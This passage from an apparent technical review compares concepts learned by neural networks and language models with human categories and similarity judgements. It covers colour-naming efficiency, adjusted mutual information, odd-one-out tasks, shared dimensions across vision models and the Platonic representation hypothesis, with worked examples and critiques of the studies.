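2. Score the same examples with shuffled explanations, and with the best rule that ignores the explanation.
3. Train another SAE on a copy of the network with random weights. Compare how many different tokens its latents respond to, as well as their explanation scores.
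4. Train the frozen-decoder, soft-frozen and frozen-encoder baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the main SAE.
5. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds, and report each score's distance from chance and from every baseline.
6. Ask people who didn't design the test to judge some of the latents, without telling them which SAE each latent came from.

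## Comparing learned groupings with human category systems

An F1 score compares one unit with one category, but what belongs in a category also depends on the other categories in the system. English speakers call fewer things "red" because they also have the words "orange" and "pink", and anyone sorting animals into birds and mammals has to put bats in one of the two groups. Researchers therefore also compare whole systems of categories, to see whether a model's representations divide a set of items the way people do.

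### Agreement and typicality

Suppose people sort eight items into birds (robin, sparrow, eagle, penguin) and furniture (chair, table, sofa, lamp). A clustering program produces the same two groups, except that it puts the penguin with the furniture. The program's groups have no names, so researchers measure how many bits one grouping U gives about the other, V. Here this mutual information is 0.549 bits out of a possible 1. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then corrects for chance:

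AMI = (I(U; V) − E) / (½[H(U) + H(V)] − E),

where H is the entropy of a grouping and E is the average mutual information after shuffling the items among groups of the same sizes. In this example E is 0.120 and the entropies are 1 and 0.954, so AMI is 0.50. Identical groupings score 1, and chance agreement scores 0 on average.

The correction matters most when there are many groups. If the program put every item in its own group, the groups would share the full 1 bit with the human categories. But any shuffled version would too, so the AMI would be 0.

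AMI treats a penguin and a robin as equally good birds. People don't, and psychologists measure the difference by asking them to rate each item's typicality. A common test of a model takes the similarity between its vectors for "robin" and "bird", does the same for every other bird, and compares the resulting order with people's. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

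where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. If people's order is robin, sparrow, eagle, penguin and the model's is eagle, sparrow, robin, penguin, then Σd² is 8 and ρ is 0.2. A model could group every item correctly and still have a ρ of 0, because AMI ignores the order within a group.

### Colour words as a compressed code

If human categories are themselves efficient codes, there is some reason to expect a learner under pressure to compress to arrive at them. Colour words provide the best test, because researchers have data on how speakers of many languages divide the same range of colours. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, along with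 similar data for American English.

In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener works out the colour from it. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred, and is modelled as a Gaussian centred on the chip in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to people. The complexity of a vocabulary is the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. A language with a single word covering all colours has a complexity of 0, and one with eight equally common words and sharp boundaries has a complexity of 3. Accuracy is the information the word gives the listener about the colour.

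An efficient vocabulary minimises F_β, which is complexity minus β times accuracy. This is the information bottleneck with words as the code. As β rises above 1, the best vocabulary goes from a single word to one for each colour, gaining categories in sudden steps. A language's loss is

ε = min over β of (F_β[language] − F_β\*) / β,

where F_β\* is the lowest value that any vocabulary could reach.

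The average loss was 0.18 bits (standard deviation 0.07). It was also 0.18 bits when Zaslavsky and colleagues compared each language with the best vocabulary of equal complexity, so a typical language conveys 0.18 bits less than it could. Under the rival theory they tested, which is based on the number of colour words instead of bits, the average loss was 0.70. They used four-fifths of the languages at a time to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour, then tested the model on the remaining fifth, which reduces the risk that it fits only the data used to build it.

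A small loss is not enough to show that categories are human-like, because artificial vocabularies with randomly placed, rounded categories often come closer to the limit than the surveyed languages do, including some that look quite different from those languages. The resemblance between the optimal vocabularies and the real ones is stronger evidence. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average distance between a language and its matching optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the rival theory.

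The calculation also uses information about people before any compression. CIELAB describes how colours look to people, and the estimates of what people need to talk about come from how they name colours. These results therefore support the claim that a compressor would divide colours much as people do if it shared their perception and needs.

Artificial neural networks can also develop efficient colour vocabularies, which suggests that this efficiency would not need a human brain. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained networks to play a game in which one had to communicate a colour to another. The resulting vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, provided that the networks used discrete symbols. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication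 explains efficient color naming systems* (2023), Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier found that networks reached efficient, human-like vocabularies most clearly when they both communicated and learned from earlier networks. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the efficiency account to names for household objects and animals.

#### Variation among languages

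Languages lie near the same limit but at different points along it. According to *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), small changes in β account for much of the variation among them. For example, English "blue" covers colours that Greek divides into *galazio* (light) and *ble* (dark) (*Colour in Translation Data Models and Benchmarking for Cross Linguistic Colour Naming*). A program that found two units for blue would match Greek better than English, but the theory gives no reason to treat either language as the correct standard.

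Speakers of one language can also disagree about colour names. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* describes a study of the Hadza, a people of Tanzania, in which participants could name on average only 11.7 of 23 colour tiles. The group gave each tile about eight different names. Their groupings still had a good deal of common structure, since 74% of the sets of tiles to which one person gave the same name fell entirely within a single colour category found in many other languages.

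Models can learn from text how categories vary between languages. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 divided light from dark blue when prompted in Russian, as Russian speakers do. A test that compares a model with "human categories" therefore has to specify whose categories it uses.

### Compression in human and machine learners

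The colour studies describe languages that developed over many generations. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, asked whether individual people also compress efficiently when they learn a new category. Their model minimises I(X; C) + β × (average distortion), where X is an example and C is the concept under which the learner files it. The distortion mixes two kinds of error:

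d = α × (error in predicting the label) + (1 − α) × ‖x − x̂‖²,

where x lists the example's features and x̂ is the average for the concept. A learner with α = 1 cares only about the label, and one with α = 0 only about appearance.

In one classic experiment, people learned to sort drawings of rocket ships that differed in tail, wings, nose and porthole. The best version of the model explained 93% of the variation in their answers. It explained 82% for ellipses that differed in width and brightness, whereas older models with more adjustable parameters had explained over 99%. It also wrongly predicted the difficulty of one of six well-known sorting tasks, a task that people find easier than three of the others.

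Because Imel and Zaslavsky chose α and β to fit people's answers, the good fits show that people's behaviour resembles some efficient code, but not that the code is the best one for a goal fixed beforehand. The best-fitting α for the rocket ships was 0.12, so appearance had much more weight than the label.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked 39 language models to name the 330 colours using 14 English colour words. Larger models trained to follow instructions did better, but none matched English exactly. Olmo 2 32B's categories looked more like those of Mayoruna, a language of the Amazon, than those of English. If its categories had been compared only with English, this result would have looked like a simple failure.

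The main experiment used invented words such as "Tovo" and "Blim", so that the models couldn't just repeat English. A model saw examples that paired these words with colours at random, and then named all 330 colours. A random sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, for up to 13 rounds. The prompt described each colour only as three numbers called "features".

The categories of the four models in the main analysis came close to the efficiency limit within about four rounds. Google's Gemini 2.0 reached the same range of complexity as human languages, while the other three settled on simpler vocabularies. Among smaller models, 19 of 20 chains ended with one word for all colours. In the hardest version, with 14 words, Gemini's categories were more efficient and more human-like than those from a simple rule that gives each colour the name of its nearest example. The leading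 open models' categories were less human-like than the rule's.

This is good evidence that a model can impose efficient categories on random input, but weaker evidence that such categories would develop without human language, because colours often appear in text as three numbers and the models were trained on a lot of text about colours. Imel and Zaslavsky leave open where this tendency comes from.

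### Everyday categories in more than 40 models

Categories such as furniture have no agreed space like CIELAB, so researchers have to compare them with a model's own vectors. Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Tokens to Thoughts* with more than 40 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, which contain 48, 552 and 449 items, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories.

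They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded its vector at every layer. They then grouped the vectors with k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories. K-means starts from random centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps.

At each model's best layer, AMI averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did better than much larger models. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas most of the others predict the next word from the text before it. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word by predicting its neighbours, did about as well as the best layers of modern models, so sorting nouns into broad kinds evidently doesn't require a powerful predictor.

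These scores are well above chance, but it is hard to say how far they fall short of what is possible, because Shani and colleagues don't compare one group of people with another. Some of the human answers are also debatable. The 1973 list of birds includes the bat as a very poor example, so a model that grouped bats with mammals would lose points.

The exact values are also uncertain. The text gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for input vectors, which the model has not yet processed in context, but an appendix table gives 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and less than 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B.

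#### Weak agreement on typicality

Most correlations with people's typicality ratings were below 0.2. The table shows some examples, including the part of CLIP that processes text.

| Vectors | 48 items | 552 items | 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, input | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BERT-large, input | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, layer with highest AMI | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CLIP text model, input | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
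| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

In BERT-large, the layer that best separated the categories was worse at ranking their members by typicality than the input vectors were. Word2Vec also learns by predicting text, but it did better than nearly all the language models, so a model can learn to predict without losing typicality.

The measure itself is fairly crude. A single vector for "bat" has to cover both the animal and the sports equipment, and a model may represent typicality in some way other than closeness to the category's name. (The caption to these results says that higher human scores mean less typical items, which would make a positive correlation a bad sign. Shani and colleagues presumably reversed the scale first.)

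#### Categories during training

Shani and colleagues examined 57 published copies of OLMo-7B, saved at points in its training from roughly 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. AMI with human categories rose quickly at first and then slowly, with some fluctuation between copies. Meanwhile, the layer with the highest AMI moved from layer 28 towards the middle of the network. Broad categories therefore formed early, while the model was learning only to predict text. Studying one model's training is not enough to tell whether pressure to compress produced them.

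### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also scored each grouping on how well it balances compression against lost detail:

L = [log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + β × (1/n) Σ n_c σ_c².

Here n is the number of items, n_c is the number in group c, and σ_c² is the average squared distance between the group's vectors and their centre. The first part is complexity, in bits, and the second is distortion. They set β to 1, so a lower L means a better balance by this measure.

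The k-means clusters nearly always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories to keep nuance and flexibility.

The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the distortion is calculated from the model's own vectors and k-means searches for the groups that minimise it. For a given number of groups, human categories cannot have lower distortion than the best clusters k-means could find.

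Suppose a model places six animals on a line: a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a flying fish at 2, a herring at 4, a penguin at 5 and a cod at 6. With two clusters, k-means can separate the first three from the last three. The average squared distance from the centre is 0.67 in each cluster. For the human categories, it is 4.67 for birds (0, 1 and 5) and 2.67 for fish (2, 4 and 6), an average of 3.67. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so L is 1.67 for the clusters and 4.67 for the human categories.

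Now suppose that people's own sense of similarity puts the animals on the same line but with the penguin and the flying fish swapped, so that the birds are at 0, 1 and 2. The result reverses:

| Grouping | Distortion on the model's line | Distortion on people's line |
|---|---|---|
| The model's clusters | 0.67 | 3.67 |
| Human categories | 3.67 | 0.67 |

Each grouping compresses better on the line that produced it, and neither compresses better in general. K-means clusters of random vectors would also have less distortion than human categories, even though those vectors would contain no information about animals.

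The complexity term is also biased, because for a fixed number of groups it is highest when the groups are equal in size. Eight categories of six items each have a complexity of 3 bits, the maximum for eight groups. One group of 41 items and seven groups of one item each would have a complexity of only 1.0 bit, although that would be a poor way to sort the items. The sizes of the human categories depend on how many examples the psychologists chose to include, so a high complexity may reflect their experimental design rather than how people think.

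The human categories have higher distortion, so they preserve less of the information in the vectors. A high L therefore does not mean that people keep more nuance. People's typicality ratings do contain nuance, but the formula does not use them.

Nobody seems to have raised this problem in print. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that colour vocabularies are near the efficiency limit and that language models compress more than people do, but it does not address whether the two findings use the same measure. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only a proxy for human-like concepts. They also found no significant relationship between L and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across 13 models (correlation −0.20).

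### Efficient by which measure?

People appear nearly optimal in the colour studies but inefficient in *From Tokens to Thoughts* because the studies measure loss differently. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured it in a space based on human vision and gave more weight to colours that people talk about often. Shani and colleagues measured it in a space learned by a network trained to predict text, and weighted every item equally.

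*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* reports that training also brings language models close to the information bottleneck limit for predicting the text that follows. That limit concerns words in context, so approaching it is little evidence of whether categories such as birds and furniture are the best way to group a list of nouns. A fair comparison of human and model groupings would need a measure of loss that neither people nor models had shaped, such as the error in predicting the animals' diets or body temperatures from each grouping.

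Some evidence that doesn't rely on k-means suggests that models may still have sharper categories than people. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and language models responded to emotional scenarios, and the researchers compared how far apart the answers placed different emotions. Every model separated the emotions more cleanly than people did. Telling two emotions apart took the equivalent of about 3 to 4 dimensions of a model's answers, compared with 9.1 for people's. But a group of people can look less decisive than any of its members if each draws the boundaries in a slightly different place.

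## Comparing similarity judgements of people and models

Two people who sort animals into the same groups may still disagree about whether a penguin is more like a duck or a seal. Groupings don't show such differences, so psychologists also ask people how similar things are. Researchers can compare the answers with the distances between a model's vectors. They can also use the answers to work out which properties people rely on and look for those properties in models.

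### Representational similarity analysis

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes representational similarity analysis, a standard way to compare the similarity judgements of people and models. Researchers calculate the similarity of every pair of items in each system and correlate the two lists of similarities.

Suppose people rate the similarity of a dog and a wolf at 0.9, a dog and a sofa at 0.2, and a wolf and a sofa at 0.1. A vision model might give the same pairs scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, because many photographs show dogs and sofas indoors. The top two pairs swap ranks, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 2 and Spearman's ρ is 0.5.

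Comparing similarity judgements doesn't require matching the units of one system to those of another. But rotating all of a model's vectors leaves their similarities unchanged, so even a perfect correlation would not show that any unit matched a human concept. A single number also doesn't show which properties people and models treat differently, as Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*.

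People's similarity judgements are fairly stable across tasks, at least for concrete objects. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, compared three estimates of the similarities among the same 30 tools, reptiles and amphibians. Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed the features of each item, while Americans rated how similar pairs were or chose which of two items was more like a third. Each estimate accounted for 72–96% of the variation in the others. Estimates from GPT-3, an early large language model, depended more on the task.

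### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine. If the other objects are a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick, because both are red, or with the rock, because people can throw both.

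The main collection of such judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The collection contains 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). These cover less than 0.5% of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

To test a model, researchers find the two objects with the most similar vectors in each set of three and count the third as the model's choice of odd one out. The score is the share of human answers that match the model's choices, and random guessing would score 33.3%.

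No model can score 100%, because people disagree. If 15 out of 25 people pick the rock and 10 pick the lipstick, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. The noise ceiling is the most popular answer's share, averaged over many sets of three. Zheng, Baker and colleagues estimated it at 67.3%, from 614 sets with at least 20 answers each. This is probably slightly too high, because chance inflates that share when few people answer. If 25 people chose at random, the most popular of the three objects would get about 43% of their answers on average.

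### Fitting dimensions to people's choices

Zheng, Baker and colleagues gave each object i a list of numbers xᵢ, none of them below 0, and defined the similarity of two objects as

Sᵢⱼ = Σ_f xᵢ_f xⱼ_f,

where f runs over the dimensions. The probability that a person pairs i with j, when k is the third object, is

P(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

They then looked for the numbers that minimise

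−Σ log P(pair chosen) + λ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖₁.

The published formula omits the minus sign. The first part is the code length of people's answers, apart from the base of the logarithm, and the second is the penalty used in an SAE. The method therefore searches for a few properties that compress human behaviour.

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and redness, with bread at (1, 0), a fire engine at (0, 1) and a tomato at (1, 1). The tomato has a similarity of 1 to each of the others, and the bread and the fire engine have a similarity of 0 to each other. The model predicts that 42% of people will pair the tomato with the bread, 42% the tomato with the fire engine, and 16% the bread with the fire engine.

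Rotating the dimensions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71) for bread, (0.71, 0.71) for the fire engine and (1.41, 0) for the tomato. The similarities and the code length of the answers stay the same, but bread now has a negative value, which the method forbids. In this example, the only allowed solutions with two dimensions are the original and the one with its dimensions swapped. Forbidding negative values would rule out fewer solutions if every food in the data were also red, because no object would then have only the food property.

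Forbidding negative numbers also makes the result easier for people to read, because each dimension can then only add to the similarity of two objects. A person can read an object's numbers as how strongly it has each property, and can name a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

Zheng, Baker and colleagues started with 90 dimensions, and the penalty shrank all but 49 almost to zero. A typical object had 14 of the remaining dimensions. Some dimensions corresponded to kinds of object, such as animals and food, and others to materials or colours, such as metal, wood and red. When they repeated the fit with different random seeds, about 39 dimensions had a close match in any other run. The dimensions predicted 63.7% of people's choices, which is 89% of the way from chance to the ceiling. They also predicted typicality, with a median correlation of 0.55 across nine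 categories, although it was 0.69 for weapons and −0.14 for animals.

Some dimensions of this kind have no simple name, even though they come from people's choices. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists a later set of 66, which includes "red" and "animal-related", but also "decay-related or grainy" and "music-related, hearing-related, or hobby-related".

### Vision networks rely more on appearance

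Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied a similar method to people and to VGG-16, an image network from 2014. They calculated the network's choices for 20 million sets of three photographs from THINGS. The fit produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, mainly about meaning, a mixture of both, or unclear. They rated only five of the 68 human dimensions and six of the network's 70 as unclear. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while far more of the network's were visual or mixed. For example, the network had dimensions for food and technology, but also for round things, stringy things, and green and organic things. Four other networks had a similar visual bias.

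VGG-16 was trained on photographs labelled with 1,000 kinds of object, yet it still gave meaning less weight than people do. A classifier can use any visual cue that separates its classes, whether or not people care about it.

The readable dimensions are also partly a product of the analysis, because the researchers required them to be sparse and non-negative. A linear formula could predict more than 75% of the variation in each dimension from the network's activations, so the information was present, but spread over many neurons rather than held in individual ones. When the researchers compared network and human dimensions directly, even those that seemed to match were only approximately the same.

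### Language models miss colour and texture

Language models can do the odd-one-out task without seeing photographs. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. Ramidi and Scharp report that each model's judgements gave 66 stable dimensions, that most of these were easy to interpret, and that they agreed well with human dimensions. The multimodal models' choices were closer to people's, according to the news agency Xinhua (2025). But chat models also learn from human feedback, so this study cannot show what prediction alone produces.

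Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used models trained only to predict the next token. They gave LLaMA3-70B example definitions, each followed by its word, and then a new definition without one. With 24 examples, the model supplied the right word 89% of the time. The researchers used the model's internal vector for the new definition to represent the object it defined, and compared the vectors for three objects at a time.

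The table compares the results with two older kinds of vector and with the dimensions fitted to people's answers. The last column shows how much of the gap between chance and the ceiling each covers.

| Vectors | Correct choices | Noise ceiling | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText, one vector per word | 43.5% | 67.7% | 30% |
| One vector per dictionary sense | 49.7% | 67.7% | 48% |
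| LLaMA3-70B, from definitions | 52.4% | 67.7% | 56% |
| 49 dimensions fitted to people's answers | 63.7% | 67.3% | 89% |

LLaMA's vectors did better on other tests. They put 91% of objects into the right broad category, such as food or animals. They also predicted people's ratings of particular properties, such as animals' speed, with a median correlation of 0.82.

The odd-one-out errors were most common where people had relied on colour or texture. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 similarly matched people's ratings of words less well for the senses and movement than for other properties. Part of the gap in the odd-one-out task may come from the test. People saw a particular red mug, for instance, while the model received a definition that needn't mention its colour.

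This is good evidence that predicting text is enough to learn much of how people relate concepts. It is weaker evidence that a model would divide the world into the same concepts on its own, because people had already written a definition for each object. Xu and colleagues also caution that a model may not use these vectors when it generates ordinary text.

### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

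If the world or the pressure to learn favours certain dimensions, the same ones should appear in many models. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this with 162 models. For each one, they calculated the similarity of every pair of 22,248 photographs, 12 for each object in THINGS. They then approximated the table of similarities S by

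S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, which gives 8,100 dimensions in all.

To compare a dimension w in one model with a dimension v in another, they calculated the squared cosine,

s(w, v) = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²).

If each dimension were either on or off, s would equal precision times recall. For example, if one dimension were on for 1,000 photographs of animals and the other for 500 of them, s would be 0.5.

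For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one to maximize total similarity. A dimension's recurrence score is its average s across the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains when the photographs are shuffled. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the method on the same model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied considerably between models. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored close to the minimum.

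#### Shared dimensions are easier to read

People recruited online judged whether the 64 strongest photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions shared an object or idea, an appearance, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared dimensions, people saw a common object or idea, with or without a common appearance. Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time, but their disagreements can't explain such a large difference.

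A test that used no raters gave a similar result. In the most shared tenth of dimensions, 78% of the variation was between kinds of object, while in the least shared tenth, 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object.

Treating the unshared dimensions as noise would be wrong. Mahner, Lam and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarities. The loss had almost no correlation with the dimension's recurrence (0.08 in a typical model). Dimensions that people cannot interpret, and that therefore match no concept they know, contribute as much to a model's similarities as those they can interpret. The researchers did not test whether both kinds matter equally for the model's output.

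The more shared half of each model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out answers better, getting 42% right on average, compared with 37% for the less shared half and 33% for chance. The difference is reliable, but both figures are well below the 63.7% predicted by dimensions fitted to people. Models with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting activity in a visual area of macaque brains (correlation 0.74).

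#### No single cause for recurrence

Recurrence was not clearly related to a model's size or its accuracy at naming objects. Architecture also had no significant effect among 64 models trained on the same labelled photographs. Models trained on about a thousand classes scored much the same as similar models trained on about 21,000.

The training task did matter in one group of 25 networks with the same design and data. Recurrence was low in all of them, but it was highest in those trained to recognise objects or scenes and lowest in the one trained to remove noise from pictures. This is a reason not to expect every kind of reconstruction to produce shared concepts.

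Other comparisons were too small to be conclusive. Among ten models trained without labels, those that learned by comparing images had much higher recurrence than the others, but the difference was not quite significant after correction for the number of tests. Models that learned from images alone scored no lower than similar ones that learned from captions, so human language does not seem necessary for shared dimensions. No single design choice appears to explain recurrence, though some may still have a substantial effect.

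The choice of models and photographs also gives reason to expect human-looking dimensions. People built most of the models for tasks they find useful, and all the THINGS photographs show everyday objects with names. The models ranked similarly (correlation 0.81) on a second collection with more cluttered scenes, but those scenes also showed everyday objects. Mahner, Lam and colleagues add that their method cannot recover features in superposition, or features that represent a concept at several levels of abstraction, so some of the unreadable dimensions may contain structure that another method would find.

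### Are models converging?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality as they improve, whatever their data or training task. This claim is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis but concerns how networks arrange their vectors.

Huh and colleagues compared models by finding each item's nearest neighbours in two models and calculating the share the two had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. When a language model compressed text better, needing fewer bits per byte, its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the pictures more closely, even though the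 two models were trained on different kinds of data.

The agreement was still low, at no more than 0.16 out of 1. On average, the models had at most 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours in common. If the neighbours were picked at random from the 1,024 pictures, the models would have about 0.1 in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is mostly noise or a real disagreement.

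They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also show how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from those that don't. Its best vectors satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c,

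where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities are the same for both, so a vision model and a language model should arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out much of what a picture shows. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, agreement rose.

Even in the ideal world, the formula determines only the products of the vectors, so one model's units could still be rotated mixtures of the other's, as with the ball pictures.

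#### The Aristotelian reanalysis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a model's size can inflate some measures of agreement. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two whole tables of similarities. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each item is similar only to itself. Two unrelated models can therefore have tables that look alike, especially when there are few items. Deeper models are also more likely to get a high score by luck, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs.

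Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model many times, repeated the whole comparison, and found the score τ that unrelated items would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis,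 since models whose representations matched completely would also share neighbours.

Some researchers think this restriction goes too far. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that convergence extends to the broad pattern of connections among items, but weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that such conclusions can differ because studies use criteria of different strength. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, but its evidence comes from shared neighbours, a much weaker test.

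Other results on convergence are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that language models that were good at naming concepts from definitions arranged those concepts more similarly than weaker models did. But among the 162 vision models, recurrence did not rise with accuracy or size. The studies measure different things, and a model could share more neighbours with others without sharing more of its 50 main dimensions.

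#### What the shared structure might be

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging towards. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but reject the conclusion that it must belong to reality itself. The shared structure could come from the methods that produce the vectors, or from the human bodies, brains and surroundings that shaped all the data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

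Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Whether the structure of these representations comes from reality or from human data may not matter for a test of human concepts, but it matters a great deal for predicting whether a system trained on other data would develop the same concepts.

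### Training models on human judgements

Models that agree mainly about close neighbours may still lack the broad categories that people use. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) looked for this gap and tried to close it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They learned a linear transformation of a large vision model's vectors to predict people's choices on THINGS. The transformed vectors predicted 61.7% of these choices correctly, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

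A linear transformation can only reweight and mix information already in the vectors. The model must therefore have learned most of the information behind people's choices during its original training, but weighted it differently from the way people do.

The researchers used this model to generate many artificial judgements about other photographs, and trained several more models to reproduce those judgements. They then tested these models on new human judgements about sets of three. Some sets contained broadly different things, some contained three examples of one category, and others contained two examples of one category and one of another.

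| Objects in each set | Before training on judgements | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one outsider | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models were already good at spotting an outsider, but much worse at judging broadly different objects. Before the extra training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. (The trained models could exceed the agreement among people because the test compared them with the majority answer, which individuals often don't give.)

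Training with labels had not produced this broad structure either. Before the extra training, the lowest score on broadly different objects, 36%, came from a model trained to classify labelled photographs. The highest, 57%, came from DINOv2, which had learned without labels. The structure is therefore missing from standard training more generally, not just from unsupervised learning.

After the extra training, the models' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with people's response times. For broadly different objects, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. When the models learned new categories from one labelled example per category, the extra training improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. People's broad categories were thus useful for other tasks, although the original training objectives had given them little weight.

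Models trained on these judgements also became more alike. Mahner, Lam and colleagues examined nine of these models and found that recurrence rose in eight, as did the ability to predict people's choices. Human judgements can therefore cause some of the convergence between models, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a natural set of concepts when both have learned from people.

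## Learned units that match no human concept

Training on human judgements makes a model's representations more like people's, but most models learn in other ways, and some of their units match nothing that people have a word for. An SAE can learn a "tennis" latent that is inactive when a racket is visible, or a letter latent that is also active on words with the letter near the start. People who looked at the dimensions that few vision models share found many of them meaningless. These units are unfamiliar for different reasons, and compression produces only some of the units.

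| What is unfamiliar | Example | How the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Where the category ends | Tennis without rackets | Compression, by an SAE |
| The pattern itself | Faint pixel patterns that separate cats from dogs | Labelled photographs |
| The code for a familiar thing | Sines and cosines for whole numbers | Correct answers in small networks, text prediction in language models |
| The idea | Chess plans that surprised grandmasters | Playing against itself |
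| Unknown | Unreadable dimensions in vision models | Labels, captions or images alone, depending on the model |

### Patterns that people do not see

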